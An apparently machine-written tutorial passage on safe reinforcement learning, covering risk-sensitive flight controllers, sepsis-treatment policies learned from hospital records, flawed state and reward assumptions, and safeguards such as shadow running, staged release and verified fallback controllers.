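The risk-averse robot reached almost twice as many goals at the same mean cost. According to the paper's abstract, it also had fewer collisions, but these results do not show that, and they include no measure of the worst episodes.

It is also unclear whether the CVaR penalty caused the improvement. As the paper defines the training loss, the CVaR is computed from costs stored during earlier episodes and does not depend on the network's weights, so its gradient is zero and it cannot change what the network learns. The identical test results of the 10% and 5% versions are consistent with this. The difference in goals could come from chance variation between training runs, which the paper does not report.

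### An aircraft close to a stall

*Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Seres, Liu and van Kampen, 2023) trains controllers for a simulated Cessna Citation II, a small business jet used for research. The controllers must follow commands for pitch (nose up or down) and roll while keeping the aircraft from slipping sideways. The state contains the errors in these three angles, the aircraft's rotation rates and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The actions move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The reward penalizes deviations from the commands.

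They compared a standard learner, SAC, with two versions that predict quantiles of the return. One version is risk-neutral. The other uses the *Wang distortion*, which replaces each quantile level $\tau$ with

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \xi\big)$$

before averaging. They set $\xi$ to −0.5, and $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. The median, for example, is replaced by the 31% quantile. On the two roads, this gives accidents a weight of 12.6% instead of 5%, so the new road scores 5.44 and the old one 6.34.

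Over ten training runs of each method, the standard deviation of the return was 177 with SAC, 32 with the risk-neutral version that predicts quantiles, and 31 with the risk-averse version. Almost all of the gain in consistency therefore came from predicting quantiles rather than from risk aversion.

Risk aversion mattered in a more dangerous test, in which the controllers received commands to keep raising the nose, ending with a pitch of 45 degrees that the aircraft could not reach without stalling. The risk-neutral controller deflected the elevator further, and the aircraft began to oscillate and lost altitude. The risk-averse controller held the angle of attack at 10 degrees and kept climbing steadily, but it followed the commands less closely and had a lower return than the risk-neutral controller.

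This is a clear example of giving up reward for safety, but it comes from one maneuver in a simulator with ideal sensors. Seres and colleagues also suggest that the controller avoids unexplored states as well as states with random outcomes. But their critic learns only how returns vary in its training data, so it is not guaranteed to predict a wide range of returns in a state it has never visited.

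### Which assumptions fail

Neither the aircraft controller nor the AI Clinician works with a fully Markov state. The aircraft controller does not observe airspeed or altitude, although both affect the aircraft's behavior near a stall. The AI Clinician represents a sepsis patient's state as an average over four hours. Jeter and colleagues criticized this, and Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours is "quite coarse" but defended it as a compromise with the available data.

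Frost and colleagues show how much harm such averaging can do. They examined records of intensive care patients on insulin, looking at cases where a nurse or doctor adjusted the dose after a glucose measurement. When the measurement and the adjustment fell in the same time window, the processed data reversed their order in more than 70% of cases, so the high glucose that prompted an insulin increase appeared to come after it.

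They then trained three algorithms on data from 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The two algorithms designed to improve on the data clearly outperformed the baseline with the original timing, but all three did worse than the baseline with four-hour windows. An evaluation on the same four-hour data would have missed this, because evaluations on averaged data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. The simulated decision times were random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the effect may differ in hospitals. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) obtained the best overall results with steps of one or two hours.

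Another problem is that the state may omit the reason for a treatment decision. For example, doctors may stop vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care. If the state does not record that decision, stopping treatment looks like a normal response to severe illness. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that learned policies can copy this behavior. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude such patients, but had to identify them indirectly, from vasopressors being stopped shortly before death.

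The transition probabilities can also change. The Boston records date from 2001 to 2012, and both treatments and patients have changed since. An aircraft responds differently with ice on its wings or a damaged rudder. A confidence bound computed from old data does not account for such changes.

The reward is hardest to define in medicine. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that meaningful outcomes are rare, delayed and hard to specify, and that routine measurements miss factors such as the burden of treatment. A reward for survival alone is the same for a patient who recovers fully and one left with permanent kidney failure. Jeter and colleagues favored shorter-term goals such as keeping blood pressure up, but Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which improving such measurements led to worse survival. In the flight study, the reward has no term for stalling, and the risk-neutral controller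 was still optimizing that reward when it followed its command into oscillations.

Data on disasters are scarce for vehicles and aircraft. In sepsis, deaths are common, but few recorded patients received unusual treatments. More records of ordinary care would make the estimated death rate under current practice very precise, but they would not show the effect of a rarely used dose.

### Shadow running, staged release and fallback controllers

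In *shadow running*, or a silent trial, the new policy receives live data and makes recommendations that nobody follows. This tests assumptions behind a statistical bound, such as the assumption that laboratory results arrive in time for the policy to use them. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their system used some results that doctors would not yet have had. Shadow running also shows how often the policy disagrees with current practice and whether today's patients resemble those in the old records. It cannot show what would have happened if someone had followed the policy, so the policy's returns still have to be estimated some other way.

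*Staged release* provides that information by using the policy on a few cases first. If the operator chooses those cases at random, hidden causes cannot bias the comparison, and the policy's returns need no reweighting. Stages can also limit the harm from a bad policy. Suppose an operator tries the new road one trip at a time and stops at the third accident within the first 20 trips. This rule stops the release 79% of the time if the true accident probability is 20% per trip, and 8% of the time if it is 5%. In either case, the first stage can have at most three accidents. Passing it is weak evidence about rarer events, so later stages need more trips and continued monitoring.

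A *fallback controller* protects the system while the policy is running. Engineers find a set of states from which a simple, verified controller can always avoid failure. Before each action of the learned policy, a monitor checks whether every possible next state is in this set. If any is not, the verified controller takes over instead. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it, however badly the learned policy behaves. Unlike a shield computed from data, which only checks that some safe continuation exists, this method has a specific controller ready to carry it out.

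This protection applies to every episode, not just on average, and does not depend on how much data the policy was trained on. It requires correct limits on how the system can move and on sensor errors. A wheeled robot can often brake to stay safe, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so the verified controller must take over well before a stall. Seres and colleagues suggest that the predicted variance of the return could warn of flight risk. Because a learned warning has no proof of correctness, a fixed limit on the angle of attack would be a safer trigger.

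Sepsis treatment has no verified controller to fall back on. Handing the decision back to a doctor restores the baseline policy, but it does not remove the fluid the patient has already received. Fallback also changes what an operator has to evaluate. If a vehicle's verified controller takes over on one trip in five, a bound on the learned policy's return no longer describes the whole system, so the operator has to estimate the return of the two controllers together.
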